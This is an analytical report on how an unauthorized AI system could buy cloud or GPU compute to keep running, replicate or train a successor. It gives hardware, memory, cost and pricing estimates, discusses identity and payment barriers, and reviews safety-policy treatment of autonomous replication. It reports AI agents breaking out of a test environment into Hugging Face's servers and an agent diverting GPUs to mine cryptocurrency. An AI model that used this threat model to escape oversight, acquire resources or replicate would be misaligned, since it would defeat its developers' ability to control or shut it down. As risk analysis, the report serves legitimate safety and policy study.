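# Converting money into compute through cloud and GPU rental markets

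## What does it take to turn money into compute, and who might do it without authorization?

Compute is computing capacity for artificial intelligence (AI) work. Cloud companies rent it out by the hour, and manufacturers and distributors sell the chips that supply it. Many AI developers own no chips. An AI system running without the permission of the people responsible for it would also need compute to keep running, run more copies of itself or train a successor. The usual way to get compute is to pay for it. An "unauthorized buyer" is either such a system paying for compute or a person paying on its behalf.

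### The hardware and how to count it

AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), also known as accelerators, which perform many simple calculations at once. Engineers first built these chips to draw images, but the design also suits AI because models mostly perform large multiplications that can be split into small, independent pieces. The Nvidia H100, introduced in 2022, is the usual reference chip.

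Operators usually install GPUs in servers called nodes, which usually hold eight each. A connected cluster is many nodes in one place, joined by a network fast enough for all of them to work on a single job. A thousand GPUs in a thousand buildings can do a lot of computation in total, but they are not a connected cluster.

That difference matters because AI work comes in two forms, inference and training. Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. One copy of the model fits on a single GPU or, if it is too large for one chip's memory, on several GPUs, often within one node. Copies on separate machines don't need to exchange anything. Training creates or changes a model by passing data through it and adjusting it after each batch. In a large training run, thousands of GPUs must share their adjustments every few seconds, and slow links between them leave the chips idle. Researchers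 measure the size of such a run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a modest amount of new data, often needs only one node.

The H100-hour, one H100 rented for one hour, is a common unit for measuring rented compute. Many sellers quote a price for it, and analysts can convert older and newer chips into H100 equivalents. At $3 an hour, a round figure near the quotes of autumn 2026, an eight-GPU node costs $24 an hour and $576 a day. The unit doesn't show how many chips run at once. One node running for 1,000 hours and 1,000 nodes running for one hour both come to 8,000 H100-hours, or $24,000. The two purchases are roughly equivalent for inference if the buyer can wait, but they may not be for training, since the 1,000 nodes are only useful for that if they form a cluster.

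### The scenario, step by step

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, stored as a file. Anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run the model. In the first step of the scenario, the weights leave the developer's control because an outsider steals them, an insider leaks them, or the system copies them out itself. The system or its helpers then obtain money, spend it on hardware, install the weights and supporting software, and start the model. If the running copies earn more than their hardware costs, the surplus pays for more copies.

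Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, which makes the first step unnecessary. In that case, only the purchase is unauthorized, for instance when an agent rents machines without the approval of the person operating it.

In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, said that an AI system could contact a cloud provider and move to GPUs that its developer does not control. He argued that nobody could then switch it off, because it would be paying for its own service or because the people paying would not know it was there. This argument holds for the developer but is weaker for the company that owns the rented machines, which can still close the account.

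Nobody has publicly documented the whole sequence. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) sorts recent incidents into types. Its main example is the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sourbut says that AIs have already broken out of containment and into other people's systems, while full escape remains hypothetical, though perhaps close. Others object to calling even the existing incidents "rogue". Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Gulf News that the agents did what their training had rewarded and that the test environment was badly secured. This dispute affects how likely the scenario is, but it matters much less to a seller of compute, who sees an account, an order and a payment either way.

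The barriers to buying compute depend on who places the order. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a study of agents that spread by breaking into computers, distinguishes between people who deliberately release self-replicating agents and agents that replicate on their own initiative. According to the study, the second case faces additional barriers. Some are easy to see in a purchase, where a system acting alone lacks a person's legal name and the bank account that most people have.

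### Where the concern came from

The idea of an AI that pays for its own hardware entered safety research as part of "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) dates the term to July 2023 and to ARC Evals, the nonprofit evaluator now called METR, which has since estimated how much compute rogue agents could acquire. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, gave the definition. A system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do four things by itself:

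- earn an income, whether by legitimate freelancing or by cybercrime;
- turn that income, or anything else of value it controls, into additional compute;
- set itself up on fresh machines, weights and supporting software included, and improve its own workings;
- notice that a plan is not working and switch to a different one.

The definition leaves out a model's ability to steal its own weights because the researchers wanted a threshold that would still be informative if someone else had leaked or stolen them. They worried that once large numbers of copies were running outside human control, it would be much harder to put a limit on the harm they could do, since the copies could spend what they earned on multiplying, running faster or training successors.

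The same researchers built four agents from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave them 12 tasks easier than ARA itself. Across 48 runs, the agents completed only the easiest tasks. Two of the tasks involved rented cloud machines. In one, the agent had to install a small open model on an Amazon server; in the other, it had to fine-tune a model to handle longer texts. The researchers gave the agent a working Amazon account for both, so these tasks tested whether it could use compute but not whether it could become a customer. They also reported that their agents often failed to open accounts with ordinary web services such as email providers.

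Those models dated from 2023. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes later tests in which models deployed machines from cloud providers and wrote self-propagating programs, but did not manage to replicate end to end. They had particular trouble with identity verification. Because the tests predate the survey and models have improved quickly, the results probably understate the technical abilities of late-2026 systems, although better programming does not by itself give a model a legal identity.

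AI companies began writing autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) into their safety policies soon after ARC Evals proposed the concept. When Anthropic announced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stricter safeguards to rising capability, it thanked ARC Evals for help with evaluations of autonomous capabilities. *Responsible Scaling*, from the policy institute IAPS, recounts that Anthropic's later tests of Claude 3 included a numerical threshold for ARA. The model would move to a higher safety level if it passed at least half of a set of tasks, and it passed a task if it succeeded in at least one attempt in ten. IAPS objected that such a score is hard to translate into an amount of risk to society.

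Governments adopted the phrase in May 2024. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union recognized that severe risks could come from a model's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, including through "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission". They set no threshold, but planned to develop proposals for one with companies, researchers and civil society. A day earlier, the UK government had published the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a separate text that leading AI companies agreed to at the same summit.

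Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from the same month, contains the version closest to the subject of money and chips. It defined a critical level of autonomy at which a model could acquire resources by itself and use them to run additional copies "on hardware it rents". Google reasoned that resource constraints would not hinder such a model, so it could grow a great deal. This assumes that sellers will keep renting hardware to anyone who can pay.

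Google and OpenAI have since given replication a smaller place in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes it as the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm, whether on instruction or on the model's own initiative. OpenAI moved it from the Tracked Categories, for which the company sets thresholds and prepares safeguards, to the Research Categories, because it considered the account of how the harm would come about not yet mature. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and the automation of AI research, but omits the rented-hardware level. Neither change rules the scenario out. OpenAI's definition excludes any harm that also draws on capabilities the company tracks elsewhere, such as hacking, and Google still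 lists a model's theft of its own weights among the threats its security measures guard against. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework in August 2026, so replication's place may change again.

### Four routes from money to chips

A buyer can get GPUs in four ways. The first is to rent from a hyperscaler, a very large general cloud company such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. The second is to rent from a neocloud, a younger company that mainly rents out GPUs, such as CoreWeave, Lambda or Nebius. The third is to rent through a marketplace, which connects customers with many independent hardware owners. A marketplace that runs on shared software and often takes payment in cryptocurrency tokens is called a decentralized compute network. The fourth way is to buy the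 chips and house them, often through colocation, which means renting space, power and cooling in someone else's data center.

Besides money, a buyer on any of these routes needs an identity and a means of payment that the seller accepts, available compute, and access that continues after the first day. The details of each requirement depend on the route.

| Route | Accepted identity | Accepted payment | Available stock | Continued access |
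|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler | An account in the name of a person or company, with closer review as use grows | Usually a card at first, invoices for established customers | GPUs free in the chosen region, within the account's quota | The provider can suspend the account |
| Neocloud | An account or, for large orders, a negotiated contract | Card or bank transfer, often with a deposit or commitment on large orders | GPUs that long-term customers have not reserved | The provider can suspend service, and the rental term can run out |
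| Marketplace or decentralized network | Registration on the operator's terms | Card or cryptocurrency, depending on the operator | Whatever independent owners are offering, often as separate machines | The operator can exclude a customer, and an owner can withdraw a machine |
| Purchased hardware | A buyer whom the seller may lawfully supply, and a site that will house the equipment | Usually a bank transfer, much of it in advance | Chips in a seller's inventory or a place in the production queue | Power, cooling, a network connection and people to make repairs |

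Sellers use know-your-customer (KYC) checks to find out who a customer is and who controls it. Payment is a separate hurdle. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) sketches an AI agent that earns revenue, keeps it in a cryptocurrency wallet and spends it on computing. An agent is not a natural person and would struggle to use a bank, so the design depends on suppliers that take cryptocurrency. Those suppliers can still check who the customer is. The agent also buys answers from language models run by other companies, which can cut it off.

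*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) is the closest thing to a trial of automated purchasing. It describes a network of software agents that buy their own servers and multiply, starting from one node that a human sets up. The servers form a content delivery network, which distributes files, so the experiment involves renting ordinary machines rather than GPU clusters. Its developers ran the agents' code against a replica of the Bitcoin network and the server market before any full live deployment. This kind of test can show that the purchasing logic works and that the network's finances add up, but not how a real seller would treat such a customer.

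Limited stock would constrain an honest buyer in the same way. A provider may have no GPUs free, or may hold an account to a quota, which caps how much of a resource one customer can use. A buyer who needs a connected cluster must also find all the nodes in one place. Continued access after the purchase is the easiest requirement to overlook. A copy of a model on rented hardware runs only as long as the bills are paid and the provider tolerates the account. Someone who owns the chips doesn't depend on a provider to rent them, but still needs a building and electricity, and under colocation depends on the data center operator who rents out the space.

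Stealing compute is a separate route, included here only for comparison. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes ROME, an agent from a lab associated with the Chinese company Alibaba, which diverted GPUs assigned to its own training and used them to mine cryptocurrency. Its task did not call for this, and the researchers considered it a side effect of reward-based training. ROME did not have to pay or present an identity that a provider would accept, because it already had access to the machines. It did have to avoid detection, but Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged the traffic.

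## How much compute would an unauthorized AI need?

How much compute an unauthorized AI would need depends on what it is doing. One node is enough to keep a capable open-weight model running and costs about $210,000 a year at $3 per H100-hour. Running a thousand copies of such a model might cost between $4 million and $19 million a year. Renting the GPUs for a training run as large as the largest publicly known one would cost about $1 billion. Running and training need different cost formulas because the cost of running a model depends largely on memory, while the cost of training one depends on the number of arithmetic operations.

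### Fitting a model into a node

GPUs usually hold all of a model's weights in their own memory while they run it, because fetching them from elsewhere would slow down every step. The requirement is:

memory needed = number of parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

Parameters are the individual numbers that make up the weights. Developers often release them at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. Quantization rounds them to fewer bits, which saves memory but loses some accuracy. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has one trillion parameters, so it takes up about 2,000 GB at 16 bits. Red Hat's *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2025) stores each parameter in 4 bits, which cuts the memory by about 75%, to 500 GB. A node of eight H100s, with 80 GB of memory each, has 640 GB, so this version fits with 140 GB to spare.

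The real margin is smaller. Kimi K2 Thinking, a later model with the same number of parameters, takes up 600 GB according to the technology blog Digital Applied, because its developers applied the 4-bit format to only part of the network. That leaves 40 GB, or 5 GB per GPU, for working memory. Most of this goes to the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed so that it doesn't have to reprocess it all for each new token (a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word). The cache grows with the length of the text, and every session needs its own.

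Kimi K2 uses only 32 billion of its parameters for each token. Most large open models now share this design, known as mixture of experts. This design reduces the arithmetic per token but not the memory required, because the next token may need different parameters.

Newer open models do not fit in a single H100 node. NVIDIA lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up 800 GB at 4 bits each. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to Moonshot AI's model documentation, *Kimi K3*. Before the weights were released, the cloud platform Northflank calculated that they would need at least 1.4 TB. The chipmaker AMD later installed the model on eight of its 288 GB GPUs. The weights took up 191 GiB per GPU, or about 1.64 TB in total, and a session of one million tokens added roughly 15 GB per GPU. The weights and session together would fill most of three H100 nodes.

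Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3. Northflank reads this as advice for a busy commercial service rather than a minimum, and AMD's eight-GPU installation supports that reading. The nodes that share a model don't necessarily need the fast network that training does. If each node holds a consecutive block of the model's layers, it only has to pass on the results for each token, which in Kimi K3 are one or a few lists of 7,168 numbers, about 14 kilobytes each. Responses are slower with this arrangement.

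Smaller models need much less hardware. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters and takes up 142 GB at 4 bits per parameter. Four H100s would hold it with room for many sessions at once, and renting them would cost about $105,000 a year.

### How many copies can one node run?

A model loaded into memory once can work on many tasks at the same time. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) counts each continuously running session of a model as one agent, which is also the most useful meaning of "copy" here. To produce the next token, a GPU must read the relevant weights from memory. It can then apply them to several sessions in one pass, so additional copies take little extra GPU time until the working memory runs out or each session becomes too slow.

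The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis measures how many AI agents a system can run at once by adding agents until the system misses a target for speed or response time. For *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), the company recorded agents fixing problems in public software projects and replayed those sessions on different hardware. The sessions run for up to 200 turns, with inputs averaging about 27,000 tokens. According to its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, the replay also includes pauses for the tools that agents use, with a median of about one second.

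NVIDIA published results for how many DeepSeek V4 Pro agents each GPU could support when three quarters of responses had to reach 30 tokens per second. An H200, which is essentially an H100 with 141 GB of memory, supported 1.4 agents, so an eight-GPU node would run about 11. A GB300, a newer chip that NVIDIA sells in racks of 72, supported 57.5.

Eleven copies use very little of the node's arithmetic capacity. An H100 or H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, and large jobs often achieve around 40% of that, or 4×10¹⁴. Producing one token takes about two operations for each parameter in use, or roughly 10¹¹ FLOP for the 49 billion parameters that DeepSeek V4 Pro uses at a time. Eight GPUs could therefore in principle produce more than 30,000 tokens per second, while eleven copies running at 30 tokens per second each produce only about 330. Processing the copies' inputs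 uses some of the remaining capacity, but memory is the main constraint.

Better software might raise the H200 figure considerably. Artificial Analysis built the H200 configuration itself, whereas NVIDIA tuned the GB300 one, and the company cautions that the H200 may have more room for improvement. An independent index from the research organization Epoch AI also suggests a higher figure. The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian-language report on the index, puts a GB300 at 8 times an H200, far below the 41 times in NVIDIA's results. If the smaller ratio applied to DeepSeek V4 Pro, an H200 node would run about 57 agents. But the index relies on a model of the hardware, and when Epoch checked it on Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved only about half the predicted throughput.

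Tests on other eight-GPU nodes confirm that working memory matters most. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, a node of B300s handled a load of 384 agent sessions and could keep about 43 million tokens in its fastest memory, while a node of B200s under a load of 196 sessions could keep 22 million. The B300 has 50% more memory than the B200, but the model's weights take up the same space on both, so the room left for sessions roughly doubles. SemiAnalysis also found that the H200 is competitive on value with few users but lacks the memory for heavy loads. These loads are not directly comparable with the Artificial Analysis limits, which guarantee each agent a minimum speed.

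Long sessions reduce the number of agents that can run at once. In a companion article, SemiAnalysis reports a median input of 88,000 tokens in its replayed coding sessions, with one in ten inputs exceeding 272,000. Benchmarks built on short, separate questions suggest much higher numbers of users. NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a page of standard test results, lists 58,582 tokens per second for the older DeepSeek R1 on eight B200s. At 30 tokens per second each, that would suggest almost 2,000 simultaneous users, ten times the number of agents in the SemiAnalysis test.

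A reasonable estimate is that an H100 node can run 11 copies of a trillion-parameter model, and an optimistic one is 57. Both figures come from the H200, and the H100's smaller memory could push the true number below 11. At the H100 price, each copy would cost about $19,000 a year if a node runs 11 copies and $3,700 if it runs 57. A thousand copies would need about 90 nodes at 11 copies each, or 18 GB300s if the buyer could rent part of a rack. A GB300 costs more per hour than an H100, but probably not by enough to offset the forty-fold difference in the number of GPUs.

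A stolen frontier model would probably need more hardware than an open one. Li and Bye estimate that the AI chips produced through 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents based on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the same chips could run 33 million to 171 million agents based on the most capable models. A frontier agent would therefore need 11 to 58 times as much hardware as a DeepSeek agent, and a thousand frontier agents would occupy roughly 200 to 1,000 GB300s. Developers do not publish the size of their closed models, so Epoch bases its estimates partly on the cost of an agent-hour instead.

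### Converting copies into people

Several researchers have converted compute into "human-equivalents", the number of people whose work it could replace. The results depend heavily on which quantity the conversion equates. Li and Bye use working hours. An agent that runs nonstop works 168 hours a week, as many as 4.2 full-time employees, so 11 copies match the hours of about 46 people.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) instead measures work by the amount of text produced. It draws on a METR benchmark in which models produced an average of 500,000 tokens on AI research tasks lasting up to eight hours. It treats that as one researcher's workday, allows for a factor of ten in either direction, and assumes that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as current ones. At 30 tokens per second, 11 copies produce about 200 million tokens a week,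 which equals 400 researcher-days, or the normal working week of 80 people.

*Compute as People*, a blog post by caseymilkweed, uses prices to estimate that half an H100-hour can do the equivalent of one hour of expert labor, but only on tasks that current models can already do. A much older approach compares the chip's speed with a human brain's. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* describes this method, using 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the brain, and finds that it gives about 500 times fewer workers for OpenAI than counting tokens does.

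| What the conversion holds equal | Conversion rate | Full-time workers per eight-GPU node |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours (Li and Bye) | One copy for one person, hour for hour | 46 |
| Tokens (*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*) | 500,000 tokens per workday | 80, with a range of 8 to 800 |
| Price of the work (caseymilkweed) | 0.5 H100-hours per hour of labor | 67 |
| Speed of arithmetic (Epoch AI) | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per brain | 13 |

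The figures for hours, tokens and prices are close together, but this is weak evidence that any of them is right, because all three assume that the model can do the job. If it fails at one essential step, such as passing an identity check, 46 copies may fail just as one would. Epoch similarly warns against reading its count as a number of jobs lost, because people can still do many tasks that AI systems cannot do with any amount of compute. The conversions are more useful for comparing two groups of AI systems than for comparing AI systems with people.

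### Training a new model

The cost of a training run follows from the number of operations it requires:

GPU-hours = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600)

Training GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, by the usual estimate. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so at 40% utilization (the share of peak speed that the job achieves), it provides 1.44×10¹⁸ FLOP per hour. Matching GPT-4's training compute would therefore take about 14 million H100-hours, or $42 million at $3 per hour. To finish in 90 days, the buyer would need about 6,400 GPUs running continuously in one connected cluster.

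As of July 2026, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. A run of that size would take about 350 million H100-hours and cost $1 billion.

| Model | Estimated training FLOP | H100-hours | Cost at $3 per hour | GPUs needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2×10²⁵ | 14 million | $42 million | 6,400 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4×10²⁵ | 24 million | $71 million | 11,000 |
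| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5×10²⁶ | 100 million | $310 million | 48,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5×10²⁶ | 350 million | $1 billion | 160,000 |

The number of operations is the least certain input. Epoch labels its Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimate "low-precision" and its Claude Opus 4 estimate "speculative". The Sonnet estimate started from Anthropic's comments that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars, which could correspond to anything from 1.1×10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Under the formula, renting the compute would cost $23 million to $210 million across that range.

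The other inputs matter less, but they can still change the result by about a factor of two. Training at 8-bit precision doubles the H100's peak speed, and a poorly run job may achieve only half the utilization. The $3 rental price is a round figure, and a buyer of this size would negotiate its own terms. The cost also excludes staff, data, failed attempts and the smaller experiments that developers run beforehand. A first-time developer would probably have more failed attempts than xAI or Anthropic, so the table's figures are close to the minimum for a newcomer using the same methods.

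There are no reliable public estimates of the training compute used for the closed frontier models of 2026. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth had continued for a year after Grok 4, the largest runs would have reached 2.5×10²⁷ FLOP, which would cost about $5 billion in rented H100 time. Epoch identifies Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model in its data trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

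### Fine-tuning as a middle case

An unauthorized system could modify itself by fine-tuning instead of training a new model from scratch. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter in use for each token. Fine-tuning Kimi K2 on one billion tokens, several thousand books' worth of text, would therefore require 6 × 32 billion × 1 billion, or about 1.9×10²⁰ FLOP. At the same utilization, that is 133 H100-hours and $400. Utilization is often much lower in a small job on a mixture-of-experts model, but even at a tenth of the assumed utilization, the cost would be $4,000.

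Memory is again the bigger obstacle. A standard method for updating every weight needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because it stores the pending change and running averages of past changes alongside the weight. A model with a trillion parameters therefore needs 16 TB, the memory of 25 H100 nodes, which together rent for $600 an hour. A cheaper and very common method freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, which can reduce the job to one or a few nodes.

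Fine-tuning can adjust a model's behavior or improve it at specific work, but it rarely turns an older model into a frontier one. Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards the successful attempts, can add more ability. It also costs more because the model has to generate the attempts, often millions of them. The cost falls between that of the $400 example and that of a full training run, depending mainly on the number and length of the attempts.

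### Which harms need which scale?

Writers on autonomous replication often describe its dangers without saying how many copies an AI would need to cause them. The survey *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that reliable replication could lead to a permanent loss of human control, because the developer could no longer stop the system by monitoring its service or shutting down its servers. A single rented node is enough to put a copy beyond the developer's reach, and a few copies might be enough for fraud or a cyberattack. But the node's owner can still close the account, so a permanent loss of control would require enough money and separate hardware to survive repeated shutdowns.

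The survey also describes a form of natural selection. Copies that earn more money, avoid detection or resist interference would multiply faster than the rest, and over time the population would consist of systems suited to surviving and spreading. For this to happen, the copies must differ, for instance through fine-tuning, and pass their differences on, so a large number of copies with identical weights would not be enough. Hundreds or thousands of copies over many rounds of replication seem a plausible minimum. That would cost millions of dollars a year but would not require a frontier training run.

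Competing with AI companies in research would take much more compute. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, a leading company uses 6% of its compute to run about one million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that OpenAI alone can already generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. A thousand unauthorized copies at 30 tokens per second would generate 2.6 billion a day, or about one four-thousandth as many. If a company's own models are about as capable, a rogue group of that size would hardly affect the race to build better AI. Concern about such a group would have to rest on its willingness to do things that companies will not do, such as committing crimes, rather than on how much work it can do.

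The share of world supply needed to train a frontier successor falls between these cases. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the world had more than 15 million H100 equivalents. The 160,000 GPUs in the Grok 4 example are about 1% of that. The 720 GPUs needed for a thousand copies are about 0.005%, so obtaining them on the general market would be far harder to notice than a purchase on the scale of Grok 4.

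### Cheaper inference and larger models

The small purchases are getting cheaper. Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has dropped by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year, across five benchmarks. If the cost of running a model fell equally fast, then in a year the work that now needs a $210,000 node would cost about $16,000. The saving on rented hardware is likely to be smaller, because Epoch tracks the price of AI services, which competition between sellers can lower without any change in the hardware. Technical progress accounts for at least part of the decline. According to NVIDIA, DeepSeek V4 Pro needs 73% less computation per token than DeepSeek V3.2 and 90% less memory for its key-value cache.

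The best models keep growing. Kimi K3 has 2.8 times as many parameters as Kimi K2 and uses more than three times as many for each token. A buyer who could run Moonshot's best open model on one H100 node in 2025 needs at least three nodes to run its successor. Newer chips offset this growth only for buyers who can get them.

Which trend matters more depends on the task. If a system only has to do a fixed job, such as simple programming work that pays for its rented compute, it needs less hardware each year. If it has to outperform other AI systems, such as rival freelancers or banks' fraud detection software, it needs a model near the frontier and must keep replacing that model as the frontier advances.

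It would also compete against a growing stock of hardware. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing speed. A buyer that kept the same 90 nodes over that year would have ended with less than a quarter of its original share of the world's agent capacity.

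## What does rented GPU time cost, and on what terms is it sold?

In October 2026, Microsoft Azure alone listed H100s at $1.29 to $12.29 an hour. The lower price was for a single GPU that Azure could take back at short notice, and the higher one was for a GPU in an eight-GPU node with no commitment on either side. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated that month, collects such figures from providers' price lists. Much of the variation depends on who bears the risk of idle hardware or price changes.

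### The four forms of sale

With on-demand rental, the customer pays for the hours a machine runs and can stop at any time. The customer usually commits to nothing in advance, so the provider bears the cost of idle hardware and charges more to cover it. The customer also has no claim on future capacity and may not be able to get the same machine back the next day. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), providers rarely change their on-demand prices. They wait until too much of their hardware is idle or all of it is in use, then lower or raise the price in one step.

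Interruptible capacity, also known as spot or preemptible, costs less because the provider can reclaim it for other customers. Customers again pay by the hour, and the hyperscalers typically give 30 seconds to two minutes of warning before taking the machine back. In October 2026, Azure charged 82% less for an interruptible eight-GPU node than for an on-demand one, while Google charged 43% less. An interruption ends a running model's open sessions, and loading the weights on another machine takes time. A training job loses all progress since it last saved its state.

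A prepaid block reserves machines for fixed dates. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells these as Capacity Blocks, which cost $5.97 per H100-hour in October 2026, 13% less than its on-demand price. One node for two weeks costs about $16,000. The price can't rise during the block, but the customer loses money if the project starts late, and access ends on the agreed date.

Reserved contracts run for months or years and account for most rental volume. The customer typically pays 25% in advance and owes the rest whether or not it uses the GPUs. At $2.35 per H100-hour, the going rate in March 2026, a one-year contract for one node costs $165,000, with $41,000 due up front. The customer overpays if market prices fall, and the provider forgoes revenue if they rise. SemiAnalysis reports that providers used the 2026 shortage to negotiate larger prepayments, longer terms and start dates that suited them.

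The largest contracts last four or five years, and most of the customers are AI companies. A provider can borrow against such a contract to build the cluster, so the customer's credit affects the provider's borrowing costs. Hyperscalers sometimes sign the contract and pass the capacity on to an AI company, because lenders trust hyperscalers more. A multi-year contract relies on the customer's promise to keep paying, so an unauthorized buyer would find it much easier to buy an hour of GPU time than to get one of these contracts.

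Even a very large customer's access to rented GPUs can end within months. 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's contracts for SpaceX-owned GPUs have initial terms that expire in January and March 2027. After that, either side can end them with 90 days' written notice.

Longer commitments lower the hourly price. The price-tracking company Ornn estimated in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (Ornn Data, 2026) that the hourly price of an H100 was 86% of the one-month price on a one-year contract, 68% on a three-year contract and 60% on a five-year contract. The three-year and five-year prices imply a price for the fourth and fifth years of about 47% of the one-month price. These are analysts' estimates, not offers a customer could accept, but they suggest that the H100, introduced in 2022, will still earn substantial rent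 around 2030.

### Hyperscaler and neocloud price lists

The table shows prices per H100-hour that IntuitionLabs found on October 10, 2026, mostly for eight-GPU nodes in US regions. A dash means IntuitionLabs gave no comparable figure.

| Provider | Type | On demand | Interruptible | Prepaid or committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | Hyperscaler | $12.29 | $2.27 | About $7.90 for one year, $5.40 for three |
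| Google Cloud | Hyperscaler | $11.06 | $6.29 | $7.67 for one year, $4.86 for three |
| Oracle | Hyperscaler | $10.00 | – | – |
| AWS | Hyperscaler | $6.88 | – | $5.97 for a prepaid block |
| CoreWeave | Neocloud | $6.16 | – | – |
| Nebius | Neocloud | $4.50 | From $0.79 | – |
| Lambda | Neocloud | $3.99 | – | – |

A year on one node would cost $280,000 at Lambda's on-demand price and $861,000 at Azure's. Azure hasn't changed its list price for this node since December 2023, when GPUs were scarce. Few large customers pay that price, because they negotiate discounts, but a new customer with no bargaining power is more likely to.

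Connections between GPUs cost extra. Lambda charges $5.54 to $6.16 per GPU-hour for H100s in clusters of 16 or more, at least 39% more than for a single node. Prices also vary by location. AWS charges 25% more in Northern California than in Virginia.

### The H100's price since 2023

SemiAnalysis tracks the H100 in two ways. One is a composite index of many kinds of rental price, and the other is a survey of one-year contracts. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* accompanies a price history from which these figures come:

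| Period | Composite index, per H100-hour | One-year contracts, middle half of prices |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

During the 2023 shortage, the composite price was more than twice the one-year contract price. Prices then fell for two years as more chips reached the market, and AWS cut its on-demand H100 price by 44% in June 2025. Most observers expected prices to fall further once Nvidia's next-generation Blackwell chips became widely available. The one-year contract price reached a low of $1.70 in October 2025.

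The price instead rose to $2.35 by March 2026. SemiAnalysis attributes this largely to growing use of open-weight models and AI agents. Memory chips had also become much more expensive, and server makers raised server prices by more than their own costs had risen. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new clusters, which reduced supply while demand was growing.

Rental prices rose faster for newer chips than for the H100. The price of a Blackwell B200 went from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April, according to *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks* (Tunguz, 2026), an investor's analysis of Ornn's index. Ornn's price for the H100 was $3.28 an hour on September 7, up from $2.69 a month earlier, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). In October, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz used Ornn's data to calculate rises since January of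 35% for the H100, 160% for the H200 and 120% for the B200, according to Asianet Newsable.

Both companies have a stake in this market. Ornn brokers short-term GPU rentals, and Andreessen Horowitz's cryptocurrency fund led an investment in Ornn in June, according to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*. But providers' list prices also rose. AWS raised the price of its prepaid H100 blocks by 15% between August and October, and Nebius raised its on-demand price by 17% on October 1. Nvidia told investors in November that customers renewing multi-year rentals of H100-generation chips were paying up to twice their original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026).

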